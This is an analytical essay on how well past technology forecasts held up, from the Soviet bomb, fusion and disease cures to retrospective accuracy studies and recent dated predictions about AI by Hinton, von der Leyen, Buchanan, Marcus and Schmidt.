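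The date of the first Soviet bomb also depended on Stalin, so better information about physics and ore would not have been enough to predict it. The shortages that Groves expected were real and slowed the Soviets down. But Gordin thinks Groves underrated a dictator's power to force an impoverished country to pay for a bomb anyway, and to strip eastern Europe of factories to help build it.

### Rockets and fusion

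Short examples of both correct and mistaken forecasts are easy to find, but they can't give an error rate because people tend to remember the embarrassing ones. Correct forecasts, such as American officials' 1964 announcement of the first Chinese atomic test a few weeks before it took place, get less attention.

Vannevar Bush was one of the scientists who confirmed in September 1949 that the dust came from a Soviet bomb. During the war he directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organised American military science. In December 1945 he testified before the same Senate committee that had just heard Groves. He said that a 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb and accurate enough to hit a chosen city was impossible and would remain so for many years. "I think we can leave that out of our thinking," he said.

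This was a reasonable description of the technology at the time. A year earlier, the laboratory that became NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had fired a test missile with a range of 11 miles, as *In War and Peace* (2002) recounts. Germany's V-2 had a range of about 200 miles. But in August 1957 the Soviet R-7 rocket flew several thousand miles across Siberia, and in October another R-7 put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit.

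Whether Bush was wrong depends on whether twelve years counts as "many". The early R-7 was not precise either, but by then precision mattered less because both sides had hydrogen bombs, which could miss the centre of a city by miles and still destroy it. Bush had identified the real technical obstacle but had not foreseen that another technology would make it unimportant. His advice was worse than his forecast, because a country that needs most of a decade to build a missile can't wait until the missile is nearly possible before thinking about it.

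Homi Bhabha made the opposite error, and more clearly. Bhabha, who chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, presided over the first United Nations conference on peaceful atomic energy, in Geneva in August 1955. Reactors at the time split heavy atoms, while fusion, which powers the hydrogen bomb, joins light ones. In his opening address, reprinted in the IAEA's *Celebrating fifty years of fusion* (2008), he ventured to predict that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner", which would solve the world's energy problem "forever". He noted that less than fifteen years had passed since the first fission reactor, and that nothing in basic science ruled fusion out.

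TIME's *The Atomic Future* presented Bhabha's prediction as useful electric power from fusion by 1975. Producing useful power is harder than finding a method, though his remark about solving the energy problem makes that reading understandable. Some scientists at the conference thought him highly optimistic, and he replied that he was speaking conservatively. Two days after the address, Sir John Cockcroft, the director of Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, said he thought no one could forecast how or when anyone would harness fusion, according to The Press' *Harnessing H-Power* (1955).

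Fusion still supplied no electricity in 1975. Caltech reported in the 1970s that its fusion researcher Roy Gould, even at his most optimistic, expected little help from fusion before 2000. Gould thought that, with luck, an experiment might produce more energy than it took to create the hot gas by the end of the decade. Nobody achieved anything comparable until December 2022, when an American laser experiment released more fusion energy than the laser had delivered to the target.

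According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, a questioner at the next Geneva conference, in 1958, asked Bhabha how long fusion would take now, and he answered, "Twenty minus two." Three years had passed, not two, but he kept roughly to his original date, whereas the people forecasting the Soviet bomb had kept saying it was five years away. Cockcroft had earlier said that nobody could forecast fusion, but at the end of the 1958 conference he agreed with a colleague that break-even might well take ten years, and that it would take at least ten more to learn whether a fusion power station made economic sense.

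### Two promises about disease

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, a virus. The prepared statement, which McGinnis (1984) sent to colleagues at the department, said of a vaccine, "We hope to have such a vaccine ready for testing in about two years." *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), the department's handout that day, was firmer, stating that a vaccine "should be ready for clinical testing" within two years. Most people who remember the press conference remember a promise of a vaccine within two years, which is a much stronger claim than either document made, because testing a vaccine takes years and most candidates fail.

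The Associated Press report, reissued as *AP WAS THERE*, kept the point about testing but gave the time as two or three years. NZPA-Reuter's *Researchers claim A.I.D.S. breakthrough* reported that scientists might have "developed" a vaccine in two years, and the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* reports that Heckler hoped they could have "produced" one. Heckler may have gone further when answering questions than in the written text. She later recalled asking Robert Gallo, the scientist who led the research, for a figure, and said he had told her two years. In an interview with the television programme Frontline, she called the forecast "totally incorrect".

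That judgment is harsher than Heckler's written statement deserves. American researchers began their first trial of an AIDS vaccine in 1987, about a year later than she had hoped, although there is still no finished vaccine after four decades. The statement also included a rarely quoted forecast that a blood test might be widely available in about six months. Regulators licensed the first one in March 1985, a little over ten months later.

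In February 2003, Andrew von Eschenbach, the director of the US National Cancer Institute, told the institute's advisory board that his goal was "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015" (The Cancer Letter, *NCI Director Sets A Goal*, 2003). He also forecast that the goal could be met, telling the institute's own interviewer, "We can do this by 2015" (Miller, *2015*, 2003). He distinguished this from curing cancer, explaining that doctors would eliminate some cancers and control the rest, so that people would live with them as they live with diabetes.

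His main argument was that knowledge about cancer was growing exponentially. He compared it to a penny that doubles every day, which is worth 64 cents after a week and over $5 million after thirty days, and said that research was already past the first two weeks. His evidence was that the number of published cancer papers had grown from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million, doubling roughly every nine years. At that rate, the number would grow about two and a half times by 2015, far less than the penny grows in its last two weeks. The number of papers is also a poor measure of progress in reducing cancer deaths.

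When board members questioned him in June, von Eschenbach denied that the 2015 goal was unrealistic, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003). By October, the institute was using the date to argue for funding, and von Eschenbach (2003) wrote in its budget proposal, "We will not fail!" In *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*, he recounted that a senator later asked what it would take to reach the goal five years sooner.

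When von Eschenbach set the goal, cancer was killing about 1,500 Americans a day, according to the Wilson Center's *Confronting Cancer Now*. In 2015 it killed about 1,600 a day, but the population had grown and aged, and the age-adjusted death rate had fallen by roughly a sixth. That decline is a real achievement, though it is nowhere near elimination, even in his sense of the word.

### A scientist marks his own predictions

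Unlike the others, Francis Collins published his old predictions next to his verdict on them. Collins had led the public project to read the human genome, and by 2010 he was director of the US National Institutes of Health. In *Has the revolution arrived?*, an article in the journal Nature, Collins (2010) reproduced word for word a slide of six predictions for 2010 that he had made about ten years earlier. He expected that predictive genetic tests would be available for a dozen conditions, that ways to reduce the risk would be available for several of these, and that many primary-care providers would begin to practise genetic medicine. He also predicted that genetic testing of embryos would be widely available and fiercely debated, that the United States would have banned genetic discrimination, and that access to genetic medicine would remain unequal. He concluded that all six had come true,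 "with some caveats".

The predicted ban on discrimination is easy to check, because Congress passed one in 2008. The prediction about unequal access could hardly have failed. The others depend on words like "several", "many" and "widely", and Collins himself decided what they meant. He was generous in judging the prediction about doctors, and conceded in the same article that the genome project "has not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". Many doctors may nevertheless have begun to practise genetic medicine, but a stricter judge would have asked how many. Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence?* cited Collins's article as evidence that many of the goals of genomics remained unrealised.

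Collins also chose which predictions to mark. *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* points to a 1999 article in which he described how doctors would use the genome to predict, prevent and treat disease in 2010, and to a remark in 2000 that "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" might come in another 15 or 20 years. The remark wasn't yet due in 2010, but the article's predictions were, and the six-item list is a much easier test than they are. Even so, Collins printed the list in full, so any reader can mark it again and disagree with him, which nobody could do with most of the estimates of the Soviet bomb.

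Collins also predicted, in passing, that the cost of sequencing a whole human genome would fall below $1,000 in the next three to five years, that is, by 2015. This was a better forecast than any of the six, though he didn't say whose costs would count. In January 2014 Illumina announced machines that it said could do the job for $1,000, while the genome institute that Collins used to direct put its own cost at about $1,200 in late 2015.

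## How accurate are technology forecasts when all of them are counted?

To find out how often technology forecasts come true, someone has to mark every item, including the dull ones, on a long list written before anyone knew the outcomes. Several researchers have done this and found success rates from 3% to 89%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they marked the forecasts.

The most famous list of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn, a former nuclear strategist at RAND, and Anthony Wiener. It contains 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight experts grade the forecasts. The panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely. The share was about 80% in computing and communications, and 50% or less in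 every other field. Kahn and Wiener were right about cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business, and satellites broadcasting directly to homes. They got their worst grades for human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, estimates that about 45% of the forecasts came true. Muehlhauser was studying long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and wanted to know how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They had written that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation a great likelihood, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen, or only that they thought most of them fairly likely. The book's second list, of 25 "less likely"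 innovations, favours the first reading. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The upper end of that range is odds of five to one, a probability of 83%, so they must have thought everything on the main list was likelier than that.

If Kahn and Wiener put 90% on each of the 100 innovations, and 45 happened, their Brier score is 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, which seems right, though they also wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Their skill relative to other forecasters is less clear, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations.

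Kahn and Wiener hinted at how confident they were. Most of the forecasters in the other studies gave no indication of their confidence, so a low success rate can't show that those forecasters were overconfident.

### The right event in the wrong year

Shannon Fye and three co-workers paid more attention to dates. Their *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) counts a forecast as successful if the event misses the predicted year by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event comes between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event has to fall inside it, at least in a later study by the same group. Under that rule, the CIA's first forecast of the Soviet bomb, 1950 to 1953, would have counted as a miss, just as a forecast of 1980 would.

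Under this rule, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports these rates, though its own results were much more favorable. Of the nine forecast attributes Fye and colleagues compared, only time span and method made a statistically significant difference. They concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods such as extending a trend were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early.

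Carie Mullins, one of the four, repeated the study on a larger scale for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the first study had checked 310 forecasts. For the second, analysts collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again the most accurate, and short-term forecasts again did better than long-term ones.

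Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of long-range forecasts only, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). It covered 769 forecasts, all for ten or more years ahead, from 16 documents by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and RAND. The analysts could check 435 of these, of which 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate was 37% for technology forecasts and 18% for economic ones.

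Quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, computer and mathematical models 38%, scenarios 30%, and expert opinion only 16%. The last figure is weak grounds for no longer consulting experts, because nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report and so reflect one group on one occasion. Excluding a few extreme cases, only 19 of the events that group predicted had happened by the time of the study, but those 19 unexpectedly happened an average of about six years earlier than predicted.

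Mullins also reports that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would succeed an estimated 21% of the time. But the experts succeeded 17% of the time when the extreme cases were removed. Mullins tested whether each method was worse than guessing, did not find strong enough evidence that the experts were, and treated this as evidence that they were better. The result shows only that 58 forecasts were too few to tell whether the experts were better or worse than guessing.

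In this study, unlike the earlier ones, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often (37%) as those for exactly ten (34%). However, the 30% rule allows a ten-year forecast to be off by three years in either direction and a thirty-year forecast by nine. In Mullins's own table of guesses, a random ten-year forecast has a 12% chance of success and a random thirty-year forecast 32%. So the ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, while the longest ones did hardly better than guessing. There were only 47 ten-year forecasts, but this fits the earlier finding that forecasts are less accurate over longer spans, which can't be seen from the success rates alone.

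Excluding the extreme cases, about 56% of the predicted events in the 2018 study had happened at some point, but only 36% had happened on time. A researcher who ignored dates could have reported the higher figure.

### Partial credit

Japan's government gives little weight to dates when it assesses its own technology forecasts. About every five years since 1971, it has run a Delphi survey, which asks experts when they expect several hundred technologies to arrive. The experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers (National Research Council, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, 2010). RAND invented the method to stop dominant people from swaying a group.

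The surveys now belong to the science-policy institute NISTEP. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, by NISTEP's Yokoo, describes how groups of experts reviewed the first five. The experts checked whether each technology existed when they assessed it, about twenty years or more after the survey, rather than whether it had arrived in the predicted year. The institute's Japanese review, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010), says that about 70% of the technologies had been realised "in some form".

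The success rate depends heavily on whether partly realized forecasts count. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) separates technologies that had fully arrived after about twenty years from those that had partly arrived. For the first survey, 28% had fully arrived and 36% had partly arrived. For the fifth, from 1991, the figures were 10% and 58%. The total hardly changed, but the share that had fully arrived fell by almost two-thirds. The experts may have become worse at forecasting, but the topics may also have become harder or the judges stricter, since each survey had its own topics and the assessments took place years apart.

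The first survey's total of 64% is probably also a little too high. According to NISTEP's English summary, the survey originally had 644 topics, of which the assessors evaluated 530. They included the topics due before 1991 and, apparently, any later ones that had already come true, but left out later ones that hadn't. The same summary lists some advances that experts in the fifth survey expected between 2011 and 2017, none of which had arrived by 2017: effective ways to prevent Alzheimer's disease, an explanation of how ageing works, a permanently crewed base on the Moon, and a room-temperature superconductor.

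In Japan, the assessors found that forecasts came true at high rates for the environment, safety, health and the life sciences, and at low rates for transport and energy. When a technology had failed to arrive, they most often blamed technical problems. They also blamed cost for energy, infrastructure and space, and for communications they sometimes found that another technology had met the need instead. Vannevar Bush's forecast about rockets also went wrong because of another technology, the hydrogen bomb, which made accuracy less important.

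Kott and Perconti's study of military technology had the most favourable result. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 made in the 1990s, from sources including think-tank work, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. In 2018, ten senior US Army scientists each marked the forecasts in their own field from 0 to 1. A technology counted as having arrived if any country had tested a complete system, put one on sale, or used one even experimentally. The average mark was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and command averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 0.65. Albright's panel found a similar pattern, which he explained by saying that the cost of computing was already falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

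| Study | Forecasts marked | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | A good average grade from a panel | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Event close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins, 2018 | 435 | Event close to the predicted year | 35% |
| NISTEP, first survey | 530 | Technology exists after about 20 years, at least in part | 64%, of which 28% in full |
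| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Tested, on sale or in trial use anywhere, with partial credit | 76% on average |

Kott and Perconti also give an even higher figure. They judged that at least 72 of the 81 forecasts, or 89%, concerned areas where researchers had made real advances and were still working. By this measure, a forecast of a new weapon can count as a success even if nobody has managed to build the weapon. Perconti directed the US Army Research Laboratory and Kott was its chief scientist, so they were partly judging the army's own choice of research.

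### What happens to a vague forecast

Someone has to decide what a forecast means before it can be scored. Mullins's analysts used a dictionary in which "soon" means within five years, "several" means four to ten, and "likely" and "probably" both mean that the event will happen. "May", "could" and "perhaps" mean a chance of 40–60%, and the analysts excluded such statements as non-forecasts. They would have excluded Matt Clifford's sentence about AI that "could kill many humans" for this reason.

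Kott and Perconti did almost the opposite. If a writer had said that a weapon might be possible by 2020 given enough progress in research, they rewrote this as a statement that the weapon would be available by 2020. The writer then got full credit or full blame for a forecast he had hedged. The list also includes one author's forecast that an electromagnetic gun would work on an aircraft and another's that no ground or air vehicle would have one, so one of the two was almost bound to be right.

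Experts can disagree about whether the same forecast came true. Albright's panellists differed widely on how many of the 100 innovations had happened. They agreed about satellite broadcasts but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit". In the military study, most of the assessors gave half a mark to the forecast that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, and one gave it nothing. By then the US Marines had been flying the Osprey, a tilt-rotor troop transport, for about ten years. Presumably the assessors weren't sure whether it counted as a combat aircraft.

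Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from government documents succeeded about as often as others, though they needed more interpretation. That may be because a vague statement is safer for a government than a precise one. Once an official forecast has been interpreted, there seems to be no reason to trust it less than one from an industry report. This applies only to statements that were clear enough to keep, and the analysts can't say how the rest would have done.

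Forecasts also drop out of the count when nobody checks their outcomes. In the 2018 study, analysts did not check 43% of the usable forecasts because they lacked time or information. The overall success rate would be 20% if all of those forecasts failed and 63% if all of them succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but the 35% success rate among checked forecasts is only a rough estimate for the whole set.

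None of these researchers counted the technologies that arrived but that no one on the list had predicted. Kott and Perconti admit this and say that missing a technology is as serious as making a false prediction, because an army can lose to a weapon it never thought of. The National Research Council's committee would go further and judge a forecast by whether people made better decisions than they would have made without it. This is the better test for a government, since an accurate forecast that nobody can use is worth little. It is also much harder to apply, because it requires working out what the government would otherwise have done.

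### Marking one's own predictions

Francis Collins scored his own forecasts six out of six, with caveats. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed an accuracy of 86%. The software engineer Dan Luu traced this figure to an article by Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's co-founder at Singularity University, which counts 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited. Of the 59 that were clear enough to mark, he found 4 correct, or 7%.

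The correct predictions tended to be safe, such as one from 1999 that cochlear implants would be widely used by 2019. Luu marked wrong a prediction that telephones would translate between speakers of different languages by the early 2000s, because the software was still hopeless in 2010. Phones can do this now, roughly twenty years late, so assessors who ignored dates, as the Japanese ones did, would probably have counted it as correct.

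Luu also marked other people on Wikipedia's list of futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% for the part of his 1997 book that Luu read, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10%. The rest had made too few clear predictions for a useful percentage. Luu is a severe marker, who gives nothing for a near miss and worked alone, so these figures may be too low. But Luu marked one set of predictions both ways. In 2004 the programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about computing, mostly for the next five to ten years. Read strictly, four and a half were right. With credit for being right about the general direction, Yegge would have seven or eight. So leniency alone can raise a record from 50% to somewhere between 78% and 89%, even when the marker has nothing to gain. (Yegge thought that readers had been too generous.)

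Even with outside judges, a forecaster's measured accuracy can depend on how the grades are combined. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and each volunteer could skip any of them. Of all the grades given, 12% were "true", and others have quoted that figure as Kurzweil's success rate. Luu instead averaged the grades for each prediction, and only three of the 105 came out as true.

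Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had already studied AI forecasts in a 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They gathered 95 predictions of when AI would match human intelligence, the earliest from 1950. Most of the predicted dates hadn't arrived yet, so they couldn't calculate a success rate and compared the predictions with each other instead. More than a third of the predictors expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. The experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to those whose dates had already passed.

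## How have officials' and scientists' dated statements about AI held up?

In his best-known forecast about AI, Herbert Simon, an American economist who had helped write one of the first AI programs, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". In 1985 computers could play decent chess but could barely recognise speech, and even now no machine can do everything a plumber or a nurse does. The forecast was false on both a strict reading, which holds the speaker to the full meaning of the words and to the date, and a generous one, which takes the weakest meaning the words will bear.

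Simon predicted what machines would be able to do, but he didn't expect mass unemployment to follow, a distinction later forecasters often didn't make. He thought people would move to the work in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, much as a country can make a living by selling goods that its customers could produce with less labour.

### Radiologists

In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and Google, had done much of the early work on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then allowed that it might take ten, and added that there were plenty of radiologists already. The five-year deadline passed in autumn 2021, and the ten-year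 deadline has just passed, in autumn 2026.

Hinton was right well before the first deadline if "do better than radiologists" means reading one kind of image more accurately in a test. In January 2020, researchers at Google reported that their system had beaten six radiologists at finding cancer in mammograms. But if the phrase means doing the job better, he was wrong about both 2021 and the later date, because hospitals still employ radiologists for work that no product on sale does, such as advising surgeons, carrying out biopsies and deciding which scan a patient needs.

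American regulators have approved several hundred AI products for radiology, far more than for any other medical specialty. Most detect one or a few problems, such as bleeding in the brain, and many just move urgent scans to the front of the queue. The best evidence that they help patients comes from a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women. Doctors who used AI to screen mammograms found 29% more cancers than doctors who didn't, with 44% fewer readings. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial didn't test AI alone.

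Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists turned out worse than his forecast. A doctor who started specialist training in America in 2016 would have qualified around 2021, when radiologists were in short supply. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, about 1,200, and Britain's Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the country has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. Doctors order more scans every year, and faster reading may have encouraged them. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, patients would now be waiting longer for results, whether or not hospitals used AI.

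In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected a radiologist and an AI system to interpret most medical images together. That forecast is sensible but quite different from the original, since nobody would stop training radiologists because of it.

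### Human reasoning by "next year"

On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the EU's annual budget conference that when the Union negotiated its current budget, officials had thought AI would "only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." The deadline for this forecast is therefore the end of December 2026.

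The Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference (2025) mentions AI only in passing. She was arguing that the EU should keep more of its money uncommitted, because 90% of the budget was allocated in advance and less than 4% could be moved around, and she gave AI and then natural disasters as examples. Right after the forecast, she said it was "simply impossible" to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. It was odd to give a new date one year away, since her argument needed only the point that the old date of 2050 had become doubtful, and the new date added only a risk of being wrong.

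Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request to find out where the date came from. The Commission eventually supplied its sources: statements by three company leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on.

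On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists asking von der Leyen to retract her statement. The letter described the executives' words as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", according to the excerpt reposted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025). The signatories also asked the Commission to examine companies' claims properly and to seek impartial scientific evidence. A week later two of them, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), wrote in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the letter had more than 200 signatures. They argued that the belief was already shaping policy, and pointed to a plan in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence".

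The Commission did not retract the statement. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", and added that responsible planning "is not guessing the future". The claim about faster progress would have been reasonable in May, but the statement made then, "we expect this to happen already next year", was a guess about the future. The spokesperson replaced it with a safer claim without acknowledging the change.

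Critics and the press also changed the claim, but they made it stronger. Von der Leyen had said that AI would "approach" human reasoning. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports that she claimed AI would reach it. Combs calls her remark a statement about superintelligence (AI that surpasses people), and Shrishak and Birhane say she echoed speculation about it. The speech contains neither that word nor "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most or all mental work).

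In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a formula built from polynomials can be run backwards. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the problem had been open since 1939 and that mathematicians had checked the answer by the next morning. In September OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar Millennium Prize. However, Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that formal validation could take several years. In October OpenAI released 372 papers of AI-generated results.

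Most people couldn't follow these proofs, let alone find them, so it is hard to deny that a system that finds them has approached human reasoning. On the generous reading, von der Leyen's prediction came true months before its deadline.

Whether she was right on a strict reading depends on what human reasoning is, and nobody had agreed on a test. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even the most sceptical computer scientists he knew would have named AI solving Millennium Problems as a moment to panic. He thinks AI has now passed that test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a different test, which is whether an AI system applies an abstract rule to new cases every time, however little they resemble its training. A proof can't show this, because a model may fail at a theorem a thousand times and succeed once, and the one success is enough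 if a computer can check the proof. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, went further in January 2026, saying that the large language models behind today's chatbots would never reach humanlike intelligence and that the field needed a completely different approach (Fortune, 2026).

Aaronson complains about people who keep promising to change their minds when AI does some particular thing, then choose another thing once it has. The complaint is fair against anyone who named mathematics in advance, but it doesn't apply to those who, like Marcus, asked for reliability all along.

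The signatories were right that a company leader who is raising money is a poor sole source for a head of government, and that the Commission should have been able to explain how it reached its claim, but they were wrong to treat the claim as baseless. Impartial advice might not have produced a better date, because AI researchers had predicted in surveys that the proof of a Millennium Problem was decades away. The outcome in 2026 doesn't show that the Commission had checked its sources well, since a forecast made on bad grounds can still come true. If von der Leyen had said which kind of reasoning she meant, the scientists could have argued with her about the evidence, and the question would have been answered by now.

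### "The next couple of years"

Ben Buchanan was the special adviser on AI in Joe Biden's White House. In March 2025, six weeks after leaving office, he appeared on *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an episode of Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast. He said he expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems". He disliked the term artificial general intelligence but thought it would fit such systems "in the next couple of years", quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency.

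The two deadlines are nearly two years apart, since a couple of years from March 2025 is March 2027 and Trump's term ends in January 2029. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports a third deadline, with Buchanan thinking transformative AI likely before the end of the decade. Klein spoke of two to three years.

Marcus replied within days in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, putting the chance of AGI in the next two to three years at "almost zero". He accepted Buchanan's definition of AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. His main argument concerned four abilities that he had described in a 2001 book as missing from neural networks: generalising abstractions to unfamiliar cases, reasoning over them reliably, keeping track of individuals without making things up, and understanding complex sentences. He argued that no one had found a principled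 solution to any of the four in the quarter-century since, and that solving them all almost at once, as AGI by 2028 would require, would take something like a miracle. As an example, he cited a study in which OpenAI's o1-mini often failed to multiply very long numbers, which any good calculator can do.

The argument has some force, but twenty-five years of failure are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the half a trillion dollars of investment that Marcus mentions arrived in the last few of those years. The argument also assumes that the four problems are separate obstacles. If they partly result from the same weakness, one improvement could reduce them all.

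Marcus mainly criticized Klein, who he thought had treated the date of AGI's arrival as settled. He praised Buchanan for calling for "intellectual humility" near the end of the interview. Klein then wrote to say that Marcus may have misread that remark, because Buchanan had been less sure of what to do about AGI than of when it would come. Marcus printed the correction and conceded that it could well be right.

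As of December 2026, neither forecast has reached its deadline. Buchanan's has already come true if it means extraordinarily capable systems, but people still dispute whether any system meets the stricter reading, which requires it to do almost any mental work. If an affordable system could do that, companies would presumably need far fewer office workers, and so far they haven't cut jobs on that scale.

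Marcus supported his forecast by writing that there was "a long, long, long way" from the AI of the time to AI that could match the originality of top human scientists. AI did so in mathematics about sixteen months later. This removes one of his reasons for giving AGI almost no chance, though his forecast could still prove right. If "almost zero" means 1% and AGI arrives by March 2028, his Brier penalty will be 0.98, close to the worst possible. Buchanan's "quite likely" would receive a much smaller penalty if it proved wrong.

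### Mathematicians and programmers

Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and has since advised governments on AI. His 2025 forecasts were unusually specific, and he gave several versions of them. According to the transcript in *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, he told a conference in Washington on 10 April that within one year AI would replace the vast majority of programmers and there would be AI mathematicians at the "tippy top" of graduate programmes. He presented this as what "we believe, as an industry".

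Schmidt's next forecast had a longer timeline. In a podcast recorded on 5 June and released on 17 July, he described what he called the San Francisco consensus. According to *Moonshots EP 183* (2025), a summary of the episode, the consensus was that there would be world-class AI mathematicians and programmers within one to two years. "This math thing is going to happen," he says in the transcript (Moonshots, 2025). According to Sadki's *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*, the version given at a summit in Paris on 9 July was broader and had a longer timeline, with AI transforming every aspect of human life within three to six years.

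The forecast about mathematicians was very good. Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture thirteen months after Schmidt recorded the podcast, and the outer deadline was still almost a year off. A strict judge could object that a world-class mathematician also chooses which questions to ask and helps other people understand the answers. On this point Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, and expects practical uses to follow if and when mathematicians have absorbed the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers. But most people who heard Schmidt would have taken him to mean proving hard theorems, and AI does that. (Simon had expected a computer to prove an important new theorem by 1967.)

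Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who saw this coming, and quotes Marcus dismissing the July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy". Marcus was plainly wrong if he meant the mathematics. He had a better case if he meant everything Schmidt was promising that month, but then he should have said which part. His dismissal is too vague to score easily, as is a forecast that something "could" happen. Todd, who argued in a 2025 article that AGI might well come by 2030, gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. That estimate earns a Brier penalty of 0.86, and he calls it "woefully off".

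Schmidt's forecast about programmers was wrong. By April 2026 AI had not come close to replacing the vast majority of them. On a generous reading, he may have meant that AI would write most of the code while people told it what to build. He said in the same speech that AI was writing 10 to 20% of the code in research programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was clearly thinking about the share of code. Still, "replaced" is the wrong word for that, and a student choosing a degree in 2025 would have understood it as a warning about jobs.

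By 2026 Schmidt was more careful. In another podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post, he warned that it was easy to convince yourself that completely human-like agents were a year or two away. "We don't have the science for that yet," he said. He thought the world was 10 or 15% of the way into AI's effects.

### A forecast in a government file

Most of these remarks were spoken, but Anthropic made its forecast in a formal written submission. On 6 March 2025, it told the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan, that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025).

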